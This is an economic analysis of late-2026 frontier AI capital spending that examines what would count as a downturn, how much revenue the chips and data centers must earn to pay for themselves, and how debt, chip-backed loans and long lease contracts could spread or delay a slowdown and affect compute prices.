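# Would a downturn in frontier AI investment be temporary or lasting, and what would it do to compute prices?

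## What counts as a downturn, and where AI spending stood at the end of 2026

Frontier AI investment is company spending on the chips, servers, data centers and power equipment used to train and run the most capable AI models. Accountants class nearly all of it as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years, unlike wages or electricity bills. It buys compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, run and study models. By the usual counts, this spending came to between $700 billion and $1 trillion in 2026, about twice the 2025 level, and forecasters expected more in 2027. It also made investors nervous, and AI shares fell hard in the autumn and some lenders drew back, but the largest spenders kept or raised their plans. How long a downturn would last and what it would do to compute prices depend a good deal on the level of spending when it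 starts and on what counts as a downturn.

### From lenders to customers

Outside funding for AI comes from shareholders, banks, bond buyers and private credit funds. Most of it goes through the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, of which the American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. These companies also spend their own profits from advertising, software and retail. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is buying AI chips, chiefly from Nvidia, and renting them out. Hyperscalers and neoclouds both supply computing power to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, while Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler. The labs sell the use of their models to businesses and consumers, and lenders will be repaid only if those customers' payments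 flow back through the labs and cloud companies.

Some companies in the AI supply chain are tied to each other in more than one way. Microsoft both competes with neoclouds and rents from them. udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) describes a contract with Nebius worth nearly $20 billion that runs into the 2030s, and Microsoft is also among CoreWeave's main customers. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to Investing News Network's (2026) review of the year. With ties like these, bad news about one company soon affects others. In early December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue goals for the quarter. Shares in Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, fell 9.4% on December 4 to their lowest close since May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls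 Data*.

A slowdown can begin at any point along this chain. A demand shock begins when customers want less compute than suppliers planned for. A financing shock begins when lenders and investors withdraw their money, and a supply shock begins with limits on chips, power or permits. Any of them can reduce capex, but they may not affect the price of compute in the same way.

Providers usually rent out compute by the GPU-hour, meaning the use of one AI chip for one hour. The spot price is the rent for short-term use now, and the contract price is the rent that two parties fix for months or years ahead. Both prices depend on capacity, the total stock of working AI chips, adjusted for their speed. Capex adds to that stock, so capacity can grow even when capex falls. If a company spends $100 billion on chips in one year and $60 billion in the next, its capex falls by 40%, but its compute still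 grows in the second year unless it switches off many old chips.

### Four meanings of "downturn"

Journalists and analysts use "downturn", "slump" and "bust" for at least four different events: a fall in share prices, tighter credit, slower growth in capex, and a fall in capex.

A fall in share prices means that investors will pay less for a company's future profits. It doesn't by itself cancel chip orders, and in 2026 it was a poor guide to spending. Investing News Network lists sharp drops in AI-related shares in February and March, in June, in July after the Chinese lab Moonshot released a cheap model, and in September after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Prices recovered each time. Alphabet raised its capex forecast for the year, also in July. Share prices matter directly when a company pays for chips by selling new shares, which Alphabet had begun to do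 by the third quarter.

Tighter credit means lenders charge more, lend less against the same assets, or refuse to lend. It does the most harm to companies that must borrow before their projects earn anything, which is much more true of the neoclouds than of Microsoft.

If capex still rises but by less than before, this is hardly a downturn for the companies doing the spending. It can feel like one to their suppliers, because hyperscalers' capex becomes revenue for companies such as Nvidia. If capex levels off, so does that revenue, and suppliers' shares that were priced for rapid growth can collapse even while spending is at a record.

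Only when companies spend less than they did before has investment itself turned down. Spending that has stopped growing can then follow one of three courses:

- In a temporary downturn, spending falls and regains its earlier peak within about two years.
- On a plateau, spending stops growing and stays near its peak.
- In a lasting downturn, spending stays well below its peak for longer than one generation of chips lasts, about five years.

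The threshold for a lasting downturn is five years because by then most of the chips that companies bought at the peak will have worn out or become too inefficient to run. A recovery that takes three or four years is neither temporary nor lasting under these definitions, and is best described by its length. The definitions also measure spending in dollars, so if chips and memory become more expensive, spending can return to its old peak while companies buy fewer machines than they did at that peak.

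### What the companies spent and what they planned

Microsoft and Alphabet both reported third-quarter capex below expectations on October 28. Microsoft's was $45.2 billion, including finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). That was about 30% more than a year earlier, but analysts had expected $50.7 billion. Microsoft itself had forecast more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Alphabet spent $51.4 billion against an expected $55.1 billion.

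Microsoft blamed its suppliers. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told analysts that some outside capacity due between July and September had arrived late, and that the delays involved companies that rent out GPUs. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5% after hours. A company with weakening demand would have a motive to give the same explanation, but Microsoft's other numbers mostly support it. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%. Hood said that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, and forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the December quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026). She expected some of the late capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. In the terms above, this was a small supply shock that moved spending from one period to another.

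Microsoft's total spending rose 30% from a year earlier. About 75% of it went to short-lived assets such as processors and GPUs, up from 50%, udn reports. Those shares imply that spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell.

Alphabet's quarter raises a different worry, because its capex exceeded the cash from its operations. Capex more than doubled from about $24 billion a year earlier, while operations brought in only $42.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). The company more than covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. The previous quarter was the first in its 22 years as a public company in which it reported negative free cash flow, the cash left after capex, according to CNA's *Alphabet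 shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Still, Alphabet ended September with $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of $9 billion a quarter for years. Anat Ashkenazi, its finance chief, kept the 2026 capex forecast at $195–205 billion. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We continue to expect our capex to increase significantly in 2027". She put off the details until the fourth-quarter results.

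Of the other two large spenders, Amazon repeated its plan to spend roughly $220 billion in 2026, and Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts the four companies' combined forecasts at $720–740 billion.

The older businesses that help pay for AI spending looked weak relative to the spending plans. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Amazon's online stores grew by just 2% in the quarter, and that Google earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary ones. Cloud revenue made up for some of this, more than doubling at Google. But a hyperscaler whose advertising profits shrink has to borrow more to carry out the same plan.

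### Why the totals differ

Estimates of AI capex for 2026 range over more than $200 billion, mainly because forecasters count different companies.

| Source of the total | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' own forecasts | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | $720–740 billion | No joint figure yet |
| Moody's Ratings, a credit-rating agency | The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
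| TrendForce, a market research firm | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

The Moody's figures come from Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026) and the TrendForce figures from EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The four Chinese companies on TrendForce's list account for most of the difference between the two totals in 2026, but they cannot account for it in 2027. Even if they doubled their spending, TrendForce's total would leave around $1.2 trillion for the five American hyperscalers, while Moody's forecasts at least $1 trillion for the same five plus CoreWeave. The two forecasters therefore seem to disagree about growth. TrendForce expects 60%, while the Moody's figures imply upward of 25%. Moody's said in its November 12 credit outlook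 that it expected growth to slow as investors pay more attention to returns, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026).

Even by TrendForce's figures, AI spending growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. The annual increase in dollars still rises, from about $490 billion to about $575 billion, so whether growth is slowing depends on whether it is measured in percentages or dollars.

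Rising prices also make spending a less reliable measure of capacity. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027, from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to rise by only about 36%. The average server would cost about 40% more. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines, and part covers higher prices for scarce memory and other components without adding capacity. World Journal's *美科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元* reports that Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make American data centers slower and more expensive to build, but does not expect demand for compute to weaken in 2027.

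The sums are large relative to the whole economy, but not enormous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measures AI infrastructure as a share of US gross domestic product (GDP) by adding spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend, data center construction, and networking equipment. For networking, Epoch assumes that 70% of the spending takes place in the United States, roughly in line with where hyperscalers build. Applying the same 70% to the Moody's total for 2026 gives about $560 billion, or a little under 2% of an economy of around $32 trillion. This figure is rough because it includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out builders that Moody's does not count, such as SpaceX. It also overstates the direct contribution to American output, because the United States imports many of the chips and GDP excludes imports.

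### The autumn sell-off

The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, reached its record on October 6, according to HeadTopics' *S&P 500 enters correction as AI stock sell-off erases Wall Street gains* (2026). In mid-October a chart of CoreWeave's rising bond yields spread on social media and helped set off a worldwide sell-off of AI shares. On October 29, the day after its results, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value, a company record. The worst day was November 20, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.6%, ending its worst week since March 2020, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*. That left the S&P 500 more than 10% below its peak, which traders call a correction. The Nasdaq 100 rebounded by more than 6% on November 23. Two days later it was briefly 20% below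 its record close, the usual threshold for a bear market, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 ease, but off lows of the day* (2026). It finished November about 13% below its October peak but up 7% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). On Friday, December 4, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, it fell another 2.6%.

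Some of this had little to do with AI demand. Nvidia's shares lost more than 30% in November during the turmoil around Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive and returned within two weeks. They fell again on December 4 as the company delayed its quarterly filing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) named the delay as the trigger for that day's losses, and Nvidia is large enough to pull whole indexes down. More broadly, Nazareth (2026), in *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels*, described doubts that companies could sustain the spending while regulation tightened and interest rates rose. In NDTV Profit's report, Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners expected slower data center construction and scarcer funding, but he still liked the hyperscalers because they already own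 many data centers of the kind that others would then fail to build.

By December 5, two of the four kinds of downturn had arrived. Share prices had fallen, and credit had tightened for the weaker borrowers. CoreWeave said in November that it would not sell ordinary bonds at the prices on offer, and a measure of Oracle's credit risk hit a record on December 4. Rents for AI chips had also begun to slip from a peak. Apart from Microsoft's late deliveries, slower growth in capex was only a forecast, and a disputed one. Capex itself had not fallen. Alphabet's promised details on 2027 will be among the first hard evidence of whether the market trouble has affected companies' budgets.

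## How much revenue the spending needs to pay for itself

Companies can keep increasing capital spending only while they and their lenders expect revenue from customers to cover it. How much revenue that takes depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return investors demand. Both are uncertain, which is one reason published estimates of the revenue needed differ so much.

### The yearly payment on a trillion dollars

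Suppose an investor pays one dollar for a machine that earns the same amount, A, at the end of each year for n years and is then worthless. Income that arrives later is worth less, because the investor could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. That return, r, is the cost of capital, a blend of the interest that lenders charge and the profit that shareholders expect. The machine just repays its price when all the future payments, discounted at r, add up to the dollar:

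A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)ⁿ = 1

The left side is a geometric series, and its sum is A × (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)/r. Solving for A gives the yearly payment per dollar:

A = r / (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)

The formula banks use to set payments on a fixed-rate mortgage also gives the yearly revenue, after electricity, staff and repairs, that spending needs to pay for itself. At a 10% cost of capital, each dollar spent must bring in 26.4 cents a year if the asset lasts five years, or 11.7 cents if it lasts twenty. The break-even hourly rent for a chip is its yearly payment divided by the hours it works in a year, plus its hourly running costs.

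Capex in 2026 is roughly $1 trillion. If three quarters of that buys chips and servers that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, then at a 10% rate the chips and servers must earn about $198 billion a year and the buildings and power equipment about $29 billion, or $227 billion together. At 15%, a rate that better suits a risky borrower, the total is $264 billion. The split between the two categories matters less than the rate. In a Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts computing equipment at about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus, which lowers the total at 10% only to about $215 billion.

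The life of the chips matters much more:

| Life of chips | Yearly income needed at 10% | Yearly income needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $331 billion | $368 billion |
| 5 years | $227 billion | $264 billion |
| 7 years | $183 billion | $220 billion |

At 10%, losing two years of chip life adds $104 billion to the yearly bill, while gaining two years saves only $44 billion. Hyperscalers assume lives of five to six years in their accounts, which Kshirsagar (2026) calls questionable in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* Nvidia releases a new design every year, which pushes owners to replace old chips early. But Lee and Greenbaum (2026) point out in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study, that older chips can move to less demanding work. They read the rents for older Nvidia models in spring 2026 as a sign of useful lives of five to six years or more,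 but add that a shortage of compute could also explain those rents.

Delays also raise the income required. If chips sit in a warehouse for a year because the data center has no power, and newer designs still make them obsolete on the original date, the owner has four years instead of five to recover the investment. The annual income needed for a 10% return rises from 26.4 to 34.7 cents per dollar spent, an increase of nearly a third.

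The figures above cover only one year's purchases. A company that spends the same amount every year has to earn back several years' purchases at once. After five years of spending $1 trillion a year, the required revenue is about $1.14 trillion a year above running costs. It grows slowly after that, because new chips replace the oldest ones and only the buildings continue to accumulate. The formula also assumes steady income, but rents usually fall as a chip ages, so owners need to earn more than the average in the early years.

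### What the published estimates assume

The research firm Gartner published the most pessimistic of the prominent estimates in October 2026. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capex, financing costs and a 12% return, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner expects businesses and consumers to spend at most $3.6 trillion that it can attribute to those data centers. It does not expect owners to earn the 12% return before the end of 2032, and it estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of assets are at risk of write-downs by 2030.

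Gartner's revenue target is high largely because of its 2030 deadline. The firm forecasts $7.5 trillion of capex for 2025–2030, approaching $2 trillion in the final year, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*. The $8.5 trillion of revenue Gartner says owners need is only $1 trillion more than that, so it seems to require them to recover nearly all of the money by 2030, including what they spend that year. The payback formula requires less by then because it spreads the cost of each machine over the machine's life. With the same spending, a 12% return and five-year chips that start earning the year after purchase, owners would need roughly $3.4 trillion by the end of 2030, close to the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects. But owners must also pay for power and staff out of that revenue, so they would probably miss this lower target too, though by much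 less.

The consultancy Bain uses a cruder method and gets a bigger number. Its *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026) starts from spending on AI infrastructure of up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. Bain assumes that capex will equal about a quarter of the industry's revenue, as it roughly does for cloud providers, and multiplies by four to get $6 trillion. InfoCom's *Η Bain εκτιμά ότι οι υποδομές AI απαιτούν αγορά σχεδόν 6 τρισ* (2026) reports that Bain considers the ratio ambitious but reasonable. If the ratio were 40%, the industry would need only $3.75 trillion. By the payback formula, five years of spending at $1.5 trillion a year require only about $1.7 trillion a year in revenue above running costs. The rest of Bain's $6 trillion has to cover electricity, salaries, research and the profits of companies that sell AI software without owning data centers.

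Bain expects $200–400 billion of its $6 trillion target to come from consumers and $1–1.4 trillion from businesses that use AI for tasks such as coding and customer service. It expects new markets to supply part of the remaining $4.2 trillion: $100–200 billion or more from search and advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles, drones and automated machinery, and $900 billion from uses in manufacturing and other physical industries. Even if all three markets meet these estimates, about $2.7 trillion would have to come from products such as drugs for rare diseases and new battery materials, whose sales nobody can forecast well. Bain's target also changes with the spending. A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion.

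In a Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of the projects now in the pipeline. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh counts 183 gigawatts of American capacity due by 2032. Including spending on projects that would finish later, the total is $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Using the formula at 10%, the 183 gigawatts would have to earn about $1.6 trillion a year above running costs, or about 5% of current American GDP. Much of that capacity may never be built, so the $1.6 trillion is better read as what the projects would have to earn if all were completed than as a forecast.

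Lee and Greenbaum also model costs but not revenue. They begin with Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's data center sales, assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment, and add buildings at $15 million per megawatt and new power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt. In their baseline, annual spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion. The purchases of 2027–2031 alone would need to earn about $1.55 trillion in 2032. Because the model assumes the forecast Nvidia sales will happen, it cannot show whether customers will pay to use the equipment.

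Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead take the spending as given and ask how productive AI must become to justify it. Output in their AI sector is z¹⁻ᵅKᵅ, where K is the stock of equipment, z is productivity and α is the share of income that goes to the equipment's owners. One more dollar of equipment earns α(z/K)¹⁻ᵅ. A firm keeps buying until this falls to r + δ, the required return plus the yearly rate of depreciation, which corresponds to the yearly payment above. If r, δ and α stay fixed, z/K must too, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must expect 2.7 times the productivity. That is roughly the increase needed to justify the spending they project for 2027.

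They calculate that, without further breakthroughs, the jump would add a total of 5 percentage points to American growth by 2030. With more breakthroughs, the gain could reach 58 points and AI could make up 39% of the economy. Both gains are much larger than the estimate they quote from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who built up the effect of AI task by task and expected it to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The calculation assumes that the last dollar of investment breaks even, so it shows what companies appear to expect, not whether they are right. Companies in a race may also spend more than a realistic forecast would justify, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites research in which competition for future profits has this effect.

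### What customers pay now

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the most detailed accounts of any independent lab. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, which is an annual rate of about $68 billion. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion below earlier estimates. Much of that gap may reflect a difference in accounting, because Axios reported in October that the earlier figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The two labs' annualized revenues total about $118 billion, but they are therefore not strictly comparable.

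Wachter and Wachter's data allow a rough comparison with the cost of equipment that companies have already bought or ordered. The five big American hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. They spent about $71 billion more than that in 2024 and $226 billion more in 2025, and are forecast to spend $600 billion more in 2026. At 10%, and with the same split between chips and buildings, this extra $900 billion or so must earn a little over $200 billion a year above running costs.

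The two labs' customers cover only part of that. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is about 59 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI spends a similar share, the two labs together pay the owners of the computers about $70 billion a year, and the owners must pay for electricity and staff before they recover any of their investment. Some of the $70 billion goes to suppliers outside the five, such as SpaceX. The hyperscalers must earn the rest from other cloud customers, their own AI products and whatever AI adds to their advertising sales. But much of the equipment they bought in 2026 will start work only in 2027, when the labs will probably earn more.

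Tunguz, an investor, calculates in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave* that the hyperscalers would need to grow revenue 55% a year for five years, from roughly $150 billion to the $1.35 trillion that the debt-funded build-out requires. The article gives cloud revenue growth rates of 37% for Amazon, 43% for Microsoft and 82% for Google, and Microsoft's and Google's rates have since risen. Google is ahead of the required pace, while Amazon and Microsoft are behind it.

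Business adoption has spread quickly but remains shallow. A quarter of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. Barclays analysts estimated that AI takes only about 5% of companies' IT budgets and attributed much of the strength in business hardware sales to expensive memory, ITPro reports. Anthropic's growth comes from companies that spend heavily. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

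### Why a lab's payments count only once

Adding up the revenue of labs, cloud companies and chipmakers counts the same money several times. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use its Claude models, then at the third-quarter ratio Anthropic spends $59 of it on compute, and the cloud company books that $59 as revenue. Together the two companies report $159, but only $100 has come in from outside. That $100 has to cover the chips, buildings, electricity and Anthropic's own staff. When the cloud company spends its $59 on new chips, Nvidia reports revenue too, which raises the total again without any new money from customers.

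Resale makes the companies' accounts harder to interpret. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also resell Claude to their own customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, the same dollar may therefore pass through Amazon twice, first as a sale of Claude and later as Anthropic's payment for computing power. The Week reports that Anthropic relies on the three companies for almost half of its revenue.

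Citi put the hyperscalers' combined backlog, meaning services that customers have contracted for but not yet used, at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year, according to Software Strategies Blog. Where that backlog consists of commitments from AI labs, the cloud companies will collect only if the labs' customers or investors supply the money, so it is less secure than optimists assume. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, some of it from Amazon and Google.

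Some AI revenue already comes indirectly from investors. Anthropic disclosed that "a significant portion" of its customers are AI startups that depend on venture funding, The Week reports. Revenue from these startups could fall as soon as investors pull back, so a financing shock could reduce demand for AI without any change in what AI can do.

### Can revenue catch up?

The case that the spending will pay for itself starts with revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was about twelve times that of a year earlier. By the company's measure of retention, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also seems to be short of compute, because it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term terms that cost far more than long contracts. Those purchases were a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Microsoft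 said that it, too, could not meet its customers' demand. Most of the trillions in the published estimates of the gap are for equipment that nobody has bought yet, so if revenue disappoints, companies can stop buying and limit the loss to what they have built.

The same accounts also give reason for doubt, because Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% and 144% in the first two quarters of 2026 but by 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. A lack of compute may have slowed growth, or Anthropic may already have signed up the most eager buyers. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter for another year, annualized revenue will exceed $300 billion. If the growth rate halves every quarter, it will reach about $100 billion. Cheaper models could also force prices down, since many customers do not need the best one. The Week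 cites a Bank of England estimate that companies adopting AI have raised productivity by just 0.5% over three years. Gartner forecasts that specialized AI cloud rental will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, which is less than 40% a year, and expects over 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030.

The two sides disagree about whether AI companies will be paid out of IT budgets or payrolls. Tunguz cites an estimate of $9 trillion for worldwide IT spending in 2030. Bain's $6 trillion would take two thirds of that, which is hardly possible. But Kshirsagar notes that American employers alone spend about $16 trillion a year on labor. The $1.14 trillion that five years of trillion-dollar spending would require is about 7% of that. AI companies could collect it by doing work that employers now pay people to do, or by helping workers produce more and taking a share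 of the gain.

Kshirsagar sets out what share of AI's economic gains the required income would take up, using scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an interest in the answer. AI adds $540 billion to American GDP in 2030 in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. The required income of $1.14 trillion is more than twice the gain in the modest scenario, about 40% of it in the substantial one and about 10% in the extreme one. These shares are somewhat too high because customers abroad would pay part of the bill. Still, the largest GDP gain is about twenty times the smallest, whereas shortening the life of a chip from seven years to three less than doubles the required income. Chip life matters to lenders, but the size of AI's contribution to GDP has a larger effect on the share.

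How much of the gain AI companies keep depends on competition. If several labs sell models of similar quality, customers will get most of the benefit through lower prices, and AI could do a great deal for the economy while its owners earn poor returns.

Bain puts 2031 revenue from services that already exist at $1.2–1.8 trillion a year. If that were the only revenue, and capex were a quarter of it, capex might fall to $300–450 billion. By Bain's count, the five big American companies alone may spend $780 billion in 2026. Years of spending at $300–450 billion would be a lasting downturn. If investors accepted capex at 40% of revenue, $1.8 trillion of revenue would support about $720 billion, which is closer to a plateau.

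## How debt and long contracts spread or delay a slowdown

If AI revenue falls short of what the spending requires, companies that depend on borrowed money will probably cut back first. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on capex while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*, so outsiders had to supply about three quarters of the money. Nervous lenders can force such a company to cut its orders by far more than demand has fallen. Long contracts delay cuts, because a company that has signed a lease starting in 2028 owes the rent even if it no longer wants the building.

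### From cash to purchase commitments

Hyperscalers pay for investment first from the cash their existing businesses generate. Key4biz reports that Moody's calculates the five American hyperscalers and CoreWeave took in $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, well below the $800 billion or more Moody's expects them to invest in 2026.

Bonds fill much of the gap. A bond is a loan that investors can resell to one another, and a hyperscaler must repay it from its whole income, however the data center performs. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp reports that the hyperscalers sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. Most of the recent bonds run for more than five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), so their holders cannot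 demand the money back in a bad year.

A neocloud without large profits borrows against its equipment instead. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) describes a loan of up to $8.5 billion that CoreWeave arranged in March. CoreWeave set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the GPUs and owes the debt. Meta has contracted to use the computers, and its payments should repay the loan in stages by 2032 without refinancing. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the GPUs. But Meta pays only for capacity that is available, so the lenders are exposed if CoreWeave finishes late or runs the machines badly.

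When a hyperscaler leases a building, the developer borrows the money to build it. In IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Meta-linked project with roughly $27 billion of debt that does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Labs lease chips in the same way. In June the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion, buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic.

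When lenders doubt a tenant, a chipmaker can add a guarantee. Broadcom promised to cover a shortfall if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips then sold for less than the remaining debt. But Exame notes that Broadcom's filing describes its guarantees as conditional and limited. In August Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's 20-year leases on nine buildings in Ohio, with a maximum exposure of $105 billion.

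Most of these arrangements depend on a customer's promise to buy compute for years ahead. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, treats such promises as a kind of credit. A promise raises the value of the company that receives it, which lets the company borrow more to pay for more capacity. If investors start to doubt the promises, valuations and borrowing fall together.

Hepp estimates how much debt is outstanding in each form. The estimate for private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies) is the least certain.

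| Form of debt | Amount | What the lender mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | The company's whole income |
| Loans to data center projects | $250 billion | Rent from a building's tenant |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Varies from loan to loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Rents and similar payments |
| Specialist providers' loans against chips and other assets | $35 billion | Customer contracts, then resale |

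### A smaller loan and far fewer chips

The advance rate is the share of an asset's price that a lender will lend against it. If a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, an advance rate of 80% means the lender puts up $40,000 and the owner $10,000. At 50%, each puts up $25,000. An owner with $1 billion of its own money can therefore buy 100,000 chips at 80% and 40,000 at 50%, so a drop from 80% to 50% cuts its orders by 60% even if its customers want as much compute as before. In general, at an advance rate of a, each dollar of the owner's money buys 1/(1 − a) dollars of equipment.

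The interest rate matters much less than the down payment. If lenders charge 10% and shareholders expect 20%, the same cut in the advance rate raises the blended cost of capital from 12% to 15%. By the payback formula, a chip that lasts five years must then earn about 8% more each year, or 14% more if lenders also raise their rate to 15%. A customer who is short of compute might well pay that, but the owner still has to find the larger down payment.

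Lenders advance only part of a chip's price because they do not know what a used chip will be worth. If the loan is 80% of the price, a 20% fall in the resale price leaves the chip worth no more than the loan. If the loan is 50%, the price has to halve before that happens. Some lenders also revalue the chips during the loan. After a 20% fall, such a lender would cut the maximum loan on a $50,000 chip from $40,000 to $32,000, and the owner would have to come up with $8,000 at once. Owners who sell chips to raise the money push the resale price down further. A long-term customer contract makes lenders less dependent on resale, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, but it makes repayment depend on a few large customers.

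The evidence that lenders made such a cut is thin. Waters (2026), a newsletter writer, reports that Stanley Lee told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that lenders who had advanced 80% of a chip's value over the summer now wanted to advance only 50–60%. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand. In an example from spring 2026 in Les Barclays's *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, lenders advance 50–60% of what a chip would fetch in a sale within 90 days, and up to about 70% if the borrower has strong rental contracts. For an Nvidia H100, the basic loan is only about a third of the price of a new one. Some of the difference between 80% and 50% may therefore reflect different borrowers or different measures of value. The evidence that lenders became stricter is much stronger, but the 60% fall in orders remains an illustration.

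While chips are scarce, a 60% fall in one neocloud's orders doesn't mean Nvidia sells fewer, because somebody else will buy them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* reports that Jensen Huang told neocloud executives in Berlin in October, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" Tighter loans at first move chips from weak buyers to strong ones, and they reduce total capex only when the strong buyers have enough. That point may be closer than Huang's remark suggests. In August he had told his finance team that Nvidia faced a glut of wafers and memory it had committed to buy, while the large cloud companies planned to use more chips from other makers.

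### What signed contracts keep going

In mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's adjusted measure. That measure leaves out most of their $2.8 trillion of commitments, which included about $1 trillion for data center leases that had not yet begun. S&P Global Ratings put the leases at about $675 billion, according to Hepp, perhaps because it used a different date or definition. The $2.8 trillion is about three and a half times the group's expected capex for 2026, but lease payments can stretch over decades, so it does not guarantee spending at that rate for three and a half years.

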